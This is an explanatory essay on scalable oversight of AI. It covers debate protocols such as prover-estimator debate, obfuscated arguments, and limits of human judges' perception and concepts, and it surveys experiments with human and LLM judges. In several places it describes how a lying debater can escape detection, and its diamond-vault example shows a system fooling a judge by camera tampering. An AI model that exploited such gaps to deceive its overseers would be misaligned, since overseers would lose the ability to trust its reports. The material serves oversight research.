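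Experts often reach a conclusion in a different way from how they would have to explain it. A physicist may see at once that an iceberg will float lower because they have solved hundreds of similar problems. To explain this to a layperson, the physicist has to replace that experience with many small steps, and the experience may not help them find a mistake in those steps. Barnes and Christiano suspected that experts are justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write a checkable argument that supports that confidence.

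They also concluded that the hopes based on PSPACE were too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA, where someone can write out a complete proof and a polynomial-time judge who may flip coins can check it.

### Betting on estimates instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate goes as follows:

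1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. Alice gains if they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
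5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's estimate for it.
6. At the last subclaim, Alice again bets on the direction of Bob's error, and human judgment settles the bet.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow each round, so a debater cannot make up for a late mistake with small early gains.

For example, suppose Alice claims that most of eleven studies are sound and show that a drug works. This is true of all eleven, and the judge can check any one of them. Bob treats the studies as independent. The table gives Alice's average score if the early bet has half the stakes of the last and the reward in step 1 is worth at most a quarter of a point.

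| Bob's estimate for the claim | Bob's estimate for each study | Step 1 | Early bet | Last bet | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

If Bob starts with a false estimate of 25%, he can either describe the studies truthfully and contradict himself, or misdescribe them to stay consistent and lose when the judge reads one, so he does best by telling the truth from the start.

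Now suppose Alice lies about a number that is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers from 2 to its square root into 20 ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Exactly one does, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives her main claim a probability of zero and says that one of the 20 subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 95% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she cannot predict the direction of Bob's error, so her bets gain her nothing on average and Bob wins without finding the factor.

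Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can hardly tell from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computation than she does. The bound on his computation is moderate only if each claim has few subclaims, because it contains the factor 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. For eleven subclaims, this factor is 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The proof builds Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it repeatedly consults the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some.

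### Why many weak signs can be better than a long proof

Bob can defeat a fragile argument by putting a little doubt on every part. If an argument needs all of its 20 independent steps to be correct, and each is 99% likely to be, the argument holds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An argument that goes with the majority of 11 independent signs, each 80% reliable, reaches the right conclusion about 99% of the time.

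The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be *stable*. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer is at most ε for each subclaim. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

This is the same ρ that measures fragility in the protocol of Li and colleagues.

| Argument | Doubt about each part | Conclusion holds if errors are independent | Conclusion holds in the worst case | ρ |
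|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 20 steps must be right | 1% | 82% | 80% | 20 |
| Most of 11 signs must be right | 20% | 99% | 63% | 1.8 |

The chain fails most often when no two steps ever fail together, because this spreads the errors over as many occasions as possible. The majority of signs fails most often when exactly six signs fail at once whenever any do. The majority is much more stable than the chain, but its 99% depends on the signs being independent. The formal condition has to allow for related errors. An earlier version of the paper handled these incorrectly by defining stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors corrected it by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

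Unstable arguments make debate less useful but no less safe. Bob can still beat a false claim, but he can also beat a true one if its only support is fragile. Barnes pointed out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that this rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof that a computer can check, and using prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

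Li and colleagues later removed some of the weaknesses, but the same fragile arguments still fail. In their protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average. Bob needs to understand only how Alice's argument fits together and doesn't have to estimate whether its parts are true.

Brown-Cohen and Irving used a majority vote to prove that stable arguments do exist when enough independent evidence supports a conclusion. It's less clear where to find such evidence for an intuition. Eleven doctors who trained at one hospital may share a blind spot, and eleven copies of one model almost certainly do. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, suggested a test in which debaters argue over whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only they can see the proof. They would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof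 natural, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

### What the debaters share and the judge lacks

Barnes thought the new protocol was impressive but should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She thought it was easy to find counterexamples to the hope that whatever debaters know usually has a short, stable argument behind it, and mentioned one of Christiano's, unsupervised translation. A model might learn to translate a language from a large body of text in that language, without ever seeing a translation. It may translate a sentence correctly because of faint patterns across millions of others, and have no argument that a person who does not know the language could follow.

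She also hoped for a protocol that could identify when the debaters would recognize a flaw if there was one. This would let the judge trust some long, fragile arguments, such as the proof that a primality test works. The protocol would still miss knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can understand. Irving agreed with her comment and wanted more experiments with people, as well as datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

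A lie about a translation might be easier to catch than a lie about factors. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an earlier post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, suggests that a false translation would probably contradict itself quickly. If Alice gives a word the wrong meaning, Bob can point to other sentences where that meaning makes no sense. But the judge would need translations of those sentences too, and Bob's translations may be no easier to check than Alice's.

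Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. In the mathematics, these heuristics are functions that either debater can call without knowing how they work. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways that Bob cannot answer. Letting Bob see her reasoning or her context could help keep them equal.

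This deals with unequal skill between the debaters, but it doesn't show the judge that a heuristic is sound. Suppose both debaters use the same intuitive heuristic to predict which patients will get worse, and it fails for patients on a new drug. When Alice says that a patient on this drug is safe, Bob reaches the same answer and has no reason to object. The protocol can catch the mistake only if the argument gets down to a claim that a person can judge. If the claim about the patient can't be broken into smaller claims, the judge has to decide whether the patient is safe without knowing the answer. An honest Alice with a reliable heuristic has the same problem, because she can't give the judge a reason to side with her.

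One reply to this in defense of the reduction is that human judgment and the model's heuristic are both computations, so by the extended Church–Turing thesis, a person's way of reaching the answer should take at most polynomially more steps than the model's. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this but notes that a polynomial gap can still be too large to be practical. If a heuristic takes 1,000 steps and the human version takes the cube of that, the human needs a billion steps.

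To model the gap, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the debaters a second oracle that represents the AI's heuristics. It can answer some questions that the human oracle can't, but they assumed that each of its answers can be expanded into steps a person can judge. Suppose a task takes 1,000 calls to this oracle and each call expands into 1,000 human steps, so writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob can point to the one bad call, Alice needs to write only the 1,000 calls and then the 1,000 steps behind that call. If neither debater knows which call is bad, Bob may have to look through the steps behind all of them, which takes the full million steps.

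Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered a way to expose false claims of knowledge. Bob makes up a problem whose answer he secretly knows and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice. In the factoring case, he can multiply two primes and ask which range contains a factor. If the copy cannot tell, Alice probably couldn't have known that her own ranges were empty. This is like testing a clinician on old cases whose outcomes are on file. The method works only if Bob can make problems that look like the real ones, which is infeasible for some kinds of problem. The copy could also say that it doesn't know, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no general way to show that the two problems were equally hard.

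### What an oracle leaves out

Irving explained in 2025 why theorists keep treating human judgment as an oracle even though it hides so much. Some of the strongest results about checking proofs work only if the checker can rewrite the problem as arithmetic. The best known, IP = PSPACE, shows that an untrusted prover with no opponent can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE.

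The proof replaces "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right answers when 1 means true and 0 means false, but they also give answers for other numbers. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, for example, *xy* is 15, though "3 and 5" means nothing in logic. The judge catches a lying prover by testing the formulas at random numbers like these.

A person can judge whether a study is flawed and record the verdict as 0 or 1, but nobody can say what the verdict would be if the study were "3". The method of turning steps into arithmetic therefore fails when some steps are human judgments. A result *relativizes* if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, but the 2018 debate theorem does, because Alice and Bob take turns in the same way whether or not the judge's procedure consults an oracle. Irving's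 rule of thumb is that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, at least when people do the judging. On this view, the second debater makes up for the judge's inability to turn human judgment into arithmetic.

A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for a bad one. If the oracle stands for a clinician's hunches, the theorem can guarantee that the verdict follows from those hunches, even if they are no better than chance. Evidence of whether the hunches are accurate has to come from elsewhere, such as records of whether patients got worse. Irving presented relativization as necessary but not sufficient, and noted that a single oracle models the limits of human intuition but not those of machine intuition.

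The oracle also limits how efficient debate can be. Li and colleagues think progress beyond their protocol may require opening the black box, but they find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. They compare their work with a 2026 result by Chen, Kalai and Xi, which needs no second debater in two cases. In one, the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's replies are wrong, which is again a kind of stability. In the other, the replies follow a simple algebraic pattern, though there is no obvious reason to expect a clinician's hunches to do so.

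## Limits of human perception and concepts

Even when a stronger system can state its reasons, the judge may be unable to follow them. The judge might not perceive the pattern the system relies on, such as a faint difference between two X-rays, or might lack the concept that describes it, as a dog lacks the concept of a mortgage. These limits matter less if the judge can check the result without understanding it, as anyone can test a key without knowing how it was made.

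### What a person with paper and pencil can do

The best reply to worries about these limits is that people can carry out any computation. Turing based his 1936 definition of a computing machine on a person calculating by hand, who reads a symbol, writes another and keeps track of which rule comes next. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he observed that a person with paper, a pencil and an eraser who follows instructions strictly is in effect a universal machine, which can run any program. To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of numbers and a neural network is a long list of simple arithmetic operations. A person with enough time and paper could therefore get every answer the network gets, even if they couldn't tell what the X-ray shows. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, and thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation.

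VGG16, a standard network for classifying images, does about 15.5 billion multiplications per image. At one per second, a person would need about 490 years. Suppose someone does this with a version that has learned to tell men's eyes from women's, and gets 2.3 for "male" and 0.4 for "female". They would then know that the network classifies the eye as a man's, but they wouldn't have noticed anything about the eye, and the next photograph would take another 490 years. If the two outputs had no labels, they wouldn't know that the calculation had anything to do with sex.

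Searle made a similar point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by looking up the characters in a rule book. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. A common reply is that the person is only part of a larger system, which as a whole does understand Chinese. Even if this is true, it doesn't help a judge who has to act on an answer they can't read.

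Under the paper-and-pencil reply, a person could work out every computable answer without knowing what it means. A defender of the reply could say that understanding is just the ability to answer further questions, and that a person can compute those answers too. To find out whether the blood vessels in the eye made a difference, the person could erase them from the photograph and run the network again, much as researchers do when they study networks. But someone would first have to think of asking about blood vessels, and doing 15.5 billion multiplications wouldn't give them any reason to.

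### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

Neural networks can detect things in medical images that specialists cannot. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, but the network identified it with an AUC of 0.97. This means that if you pick one man's eye and one woman's eye at random, the network gives the man's eye the higher "male" score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

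In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this result. A year later, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, using photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye clinic that had supplied none of the training data. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that another team, Munk and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans. The pattern is real, but how well a network detects it depends on the training data and the type of image.

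Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network responds to and then teach it to people. They trained VGG16 on photographs of healthy eyes and made heat maps of the regions that most influenced its answers. They also used the network to alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. From these images they formed 14 hypotheses, such as that men's retinas have more prominent blood vessels. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. On average, men's retinas had longer vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter, and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

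These differences are small, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them. Total vessel length was about 2% greater in men, but it varied by about 10% from one person to another. If lengths follow a bell curve, someone comparing a man's eye with a woman's and guessing that the one with longer vessels was the man's would be right only about 56% of the time.

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person chose the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs. They took the test again after about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the answers. The networks' AUCs measure the same kind of choice, so the results can go in one table, although the people and the networks judged different photographs.

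| Who chose | Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, before | Clinical experience | 52% |
| Novices, before | None | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists, after | 15 minutes | 66% |
| Novices, after | 15 minutes | 66% |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 photographs | 66% and 73% (two test sets) |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 173,819 photographs | 93% |
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 photographs | 97% |

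People can learn to see part of a pattern that was invisible to specialists, and years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. However, the experiment had no group that only practiced, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the differences and how much from seeing 50 answers. People also still miss most of what the largest network detects. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults from measurements that doctors already had names for, such as the angles of the vessels and the shape of the optic disc. That is better than the trained people did, but well short of 0.97.

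A limit of perception becomes a computational gap once someone has found out what to measure. If Alice says that an eye is a man's because its vessels are unusually long, a judge can measure the vessels in the photograph with software. Confirming that men tend to have longer vessels is a separate problem of data, since the judge needs photographs of eyes whose owners' sex is recorded.

### A signal that nobody can describe

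Nobody has found out what to measure in an X-ray to tell a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Most radiologists believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images, and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that they do no better than chance when they try.

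Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations, and none was enough to account for the networks' accuracy. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, which are mostly bone, made little difference. In most cases, one-ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. Some networks kept their accuracy even on images filtered until no anatomy was recognizable.

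The networks did better than chance even on X-rays reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Anyone can see 16 gray squares or write down their brightness values, but people lack a rule for combining those values. A doctor who was given the network's rule would have a formula without an explanation. The limit here looks more like an intuition with no statable reasons than a failure of the senses.

One earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays found an AUC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues think may be due to how that team reused models trained on other data. The effect also appears outside radiology. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that AI can predict race from black-and-white maps of the blood vessels in the retina.

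A judge can check whether these predictions are right by comparing them with the race patients report, without seeing the pattern. But a network that diagnoses pneumonia could pick up the same information and make more mistakes for one racial group than for another. A radiologist who reviewed its diagnoses one X-ray at a time could not tell that race had influenced them. To find the problem, the hospital would have to compare error rates between groups, using many patients whose race is on record.

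### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn new concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people don't use and tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players.

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Each position it considers produces a pattern of activity in the network, which can be written as a list of numbers *z*. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as another list, *v*, that gives the chosen continuation at least as high a score as a rejected one at every step *t*:

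*v* · *z*ₜ(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

The researchers preferred lists of mostly zeros, so that each concept involves only a few parts of the network. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where a late version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one disagreed about the best move.

Many of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, a concept had to be *teachable*. They took an early version of AlphaZero that usually chose the wrong move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, a concept had to be *novel*, which meant that activity from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce *v* better than activity from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

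The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept.

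| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an opposing pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

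The gains are encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be at least eight rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though top players do that anyway. They tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept by comparing its progress with that of a copy trained on random AlphaZero positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

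The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable, since AlphaZero is the stronger player, but it means nobody checked the moves by an independent standard. A judge deciding whether to trust a system can't use agreement with that system as the test.

Success with these players shows little about other people or other subjects. The grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess, and AlphaZero's ideas combined pieces and threats that they knew well. A judge assessing an unfamiliar kind of physics might lack that background. The filters also selected for concepts that a weaker player could learn from a few examples, and the method finds only concepts that a single list of numbers can represent. Even a player who learned all of AlphaZero's concepts could not search as many continuations as it does. The 2023 preprint notes that people can't acquire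 AlphaZero's computational capacity, but they can learn ideas that it found by using that capacity.

### Concepts that nobody could learn

Some concepts may be beyond every human learner. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think human minds are exempt from such limits, and he argued that we are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Cognitive closure is different from a limit of the senses. People can't see ultraviolet light, but physicists understand it well.

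The paper-and-pencil reply and McGinn's claim can both be true. A person can run any program and a monkey can't, but McGinn's claim is about grasping a property, and the person who spent 490 years on one photograph grasped nothing about the eye. Someone who could never understand a property might still be able to calculate whether something has it.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a bridge will stand for another ten years. Alice says it will fall because its steel has a property that no person can grasp. The judge can check how often such claims have been right about other bridges. If Bob says the steel doesn't have this property, the judge can settle the dispute only if one of them connects the property to something people can measure. If the original question were about the property itself, the judge wouldn't know what either verdict meant.

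Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about color vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical, though he later changed his mind. If his original conclusion were right, a judge could have unlimited time to study every measurement that instruments can make and still not know everything.

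David Lewis replied in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), building on an idea of Laurence Nemirow's, that Mary gains abilities, such as recognizing, remembering and imagining red, rather than learning a new fact. The lessons were a little like this, since the grandmasters saw examples of a concept but never a statement of it.

For most verdicts, it doesn't matter whether Jackson or Lewis was right. Mary could tell whether a tomato was red before she left the room, by measuring the light it reflects. Once she has seen red, she can sort a crate of tomatoes at a glance, so on Lewis's view her new ability works like a computational shortcut. This fits the reduction argument, because a judge who lacks such an ability is slower but isn't missing any evidence. Experience matters when the question is about the experience itself, such as which of two painkillers leaves a milder ache. A judge who has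 felt neither would have to ask people who have.

### Checking a result without understanding it

In 2026, mathematics produced a result that was easy to check but hard to understand. It concerns maps that turn three numbers into three others by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, any two points that are close enough together land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture is that any two points then land in different places, however far apart they are. The same conjecture can be made for any number of variables.

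On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that disproves the conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. It sends three different points (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the same place:

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

The shortest of the map's three formulas is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. It gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second point, and also 0 for the other two. Checking the remaining formulas takes a few more lines, as does confirming that the determinant is always −2. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated the same day.

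Tao (2026) explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why a brute-force search was unlikely to find the counterexample. The determinant for a map of this size could contain about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each formula, so the cancellation looks like a miracle to someone who has only checked it.

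Other mathematicians then worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao retold in simpler terms. A cubic expression can usually be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways. For example, *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 equals all of these:

- (*x* − 1)(*x*² − 5*x* + 6)
- (*x* − 2)(*x*² − 4*x* + 3)
- (*x* − 3)(*x*² − 3*x* + 2)

Multiplying the factors therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if you change one of these pairs only slightly, you can still tell from the new cubic which root belongs to the linear factor, so nearby pairs give different cubics. The conjecture ruled out this combination. To get a map on ordinary three-dimensional space, you also have to restrict the pairs to a suitable slice, and one kind of slice works. Tao could verify this by calculation but did not have a completely satisfying geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich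 and Nguyen explained in *Jacobian Conjecture* which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

People also knew that the Unique Games Conjecture was true before they understood why. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October, together with a computer-checkable version. In *Podcast about the Topic*, he describes how the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz then studied the proof closely with several other experts and GPT-6 Astra, and gave talks to explain it.

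Even when a computer has checked a proof, other researchers can't build on its ideas until somebody understands them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers each, and all submissions are public and named. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier years.

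### Deciding what counts as correct

A judge who needs only a verdict doesn't need the video. Anyone who accepts the rules of algebra can see that the Jacobian conjecture is false without knowing how or why the AI system arrived at the map, because the conjecture states exactly what a counterexample must do. Its Jacobian determinant must be a nonzero constant, and it must send two different points to the same point.

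Writing down the right conditions takes some understanding. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and tests only that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, so the company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. A formal proof has the same weakness. A computer can check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

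Many important questions cannot be stated precisely in a form that is easy to check. The rules of chess define checkmate precisely, but most of AlphaZero's evaluations are of the form "White is slightly better", which no short check can confirm. The claim "This research agent reported its results honestly" is even harder to check, because people would first have to agree on which omissions are dishonest.

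A missing concept can mislead a judge even when the judge doesn't need to understand the system's reasons. In the Alignment Research Center's example of a diamond kept in a vault, a judge who has never thought of camera tampering might define success as "the video shows the diamond". A thief who plays an old recording satisfies that definition, and the judge won't discover the theft however many times they check the video.

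## Experiments on judges who lack facts and judges who lack ability

If a knowledge gap is a computational gap, whatever closes one should also close the other. A debate that helps a judge who hasn't read a document should also help a judge who can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters. Thinking longer should make up for not knowing a fact. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on questions with known answers, so they can measure how often the judge is right.

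Many of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. Researchers usually assign the adviser an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always accepts the adviser's answer will therefore be right half the time.

### Ninety seconds with a story

Early experiments with human judges used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer picked one to three passages and wrote a short argument for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers. They had 90 seconds and could look at any part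 of the story.

The selected passages helped workers answer correctly, but adding the arguments didn't help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that fooled hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best decoy. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% when they also saw the passages, and 71.7% when they saw the arguments as well.

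One possible reason was that neither side had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

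These judges had all the data but lacked time, since reading 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes. This is a computational gap, and the debates did nothing to close it.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the story at all. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story, reply to each other over several rounds and show the judge short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

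In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. In their main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the one a model rated most persuasive.

| Debaters | Judge | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
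| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was right about 92% of the time when it could read the story, so debate recovered roughly 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the text. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

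Much of debate's advantage may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with a setup in which two consultants argue for different answers without seeing each other's arguments. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with two consultants and 73.5% with one. Rebuttals seemed to matter more on harder questions, where judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with two consultants and 56.7% with one.

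### What a genuine quotation adds

In the experiments with hidden stories, software checked each quotation against the text and marked the genuine ones. Michael and colleagues let each debater reveal 250 characters per round, so one round gave the judge up to 1.8% of an average story. They noted that an unlimited debate could reveal the whole story and remove the gap, so they deducted points from the judge's score for every extra round.

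For example, one QuALITY question is about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A judge who can't see the story can't work out whether it includes any bounty hunters, however long they think. But a genuine quotation can show that the ship talks about its masters. If the other debater can't quote a line about bounty hunters, the judge has a reason to doubt that answer.

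Khan and colleagues measured how much the quotations mattered by letting debaters use quotations, arguments or both. AI judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, because arguments added to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues warned that without verification this debater could make up a different story. A debate about a coin the judge never sees has the same problem.

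These debates therefore help largely by giving the judge a small, well-chosen piece of the missing data. This is useful when the judge can check quotations from an archive. It is less useful when a model's information comes from training and there is no document to quote, which Khan and colleagues also mention.

### The same protocol with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these included math, logic and science questions, and the sixth used images. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate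 with its accuracy when it answered the question without help.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

The middle two rows matter most because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow a debate. Debate clearly helped them when they lacked the article, but helped little or not at all when they lacked only ability. Every judge, even a weak one, did best when it could read the article instead of relying only on a debate about it.

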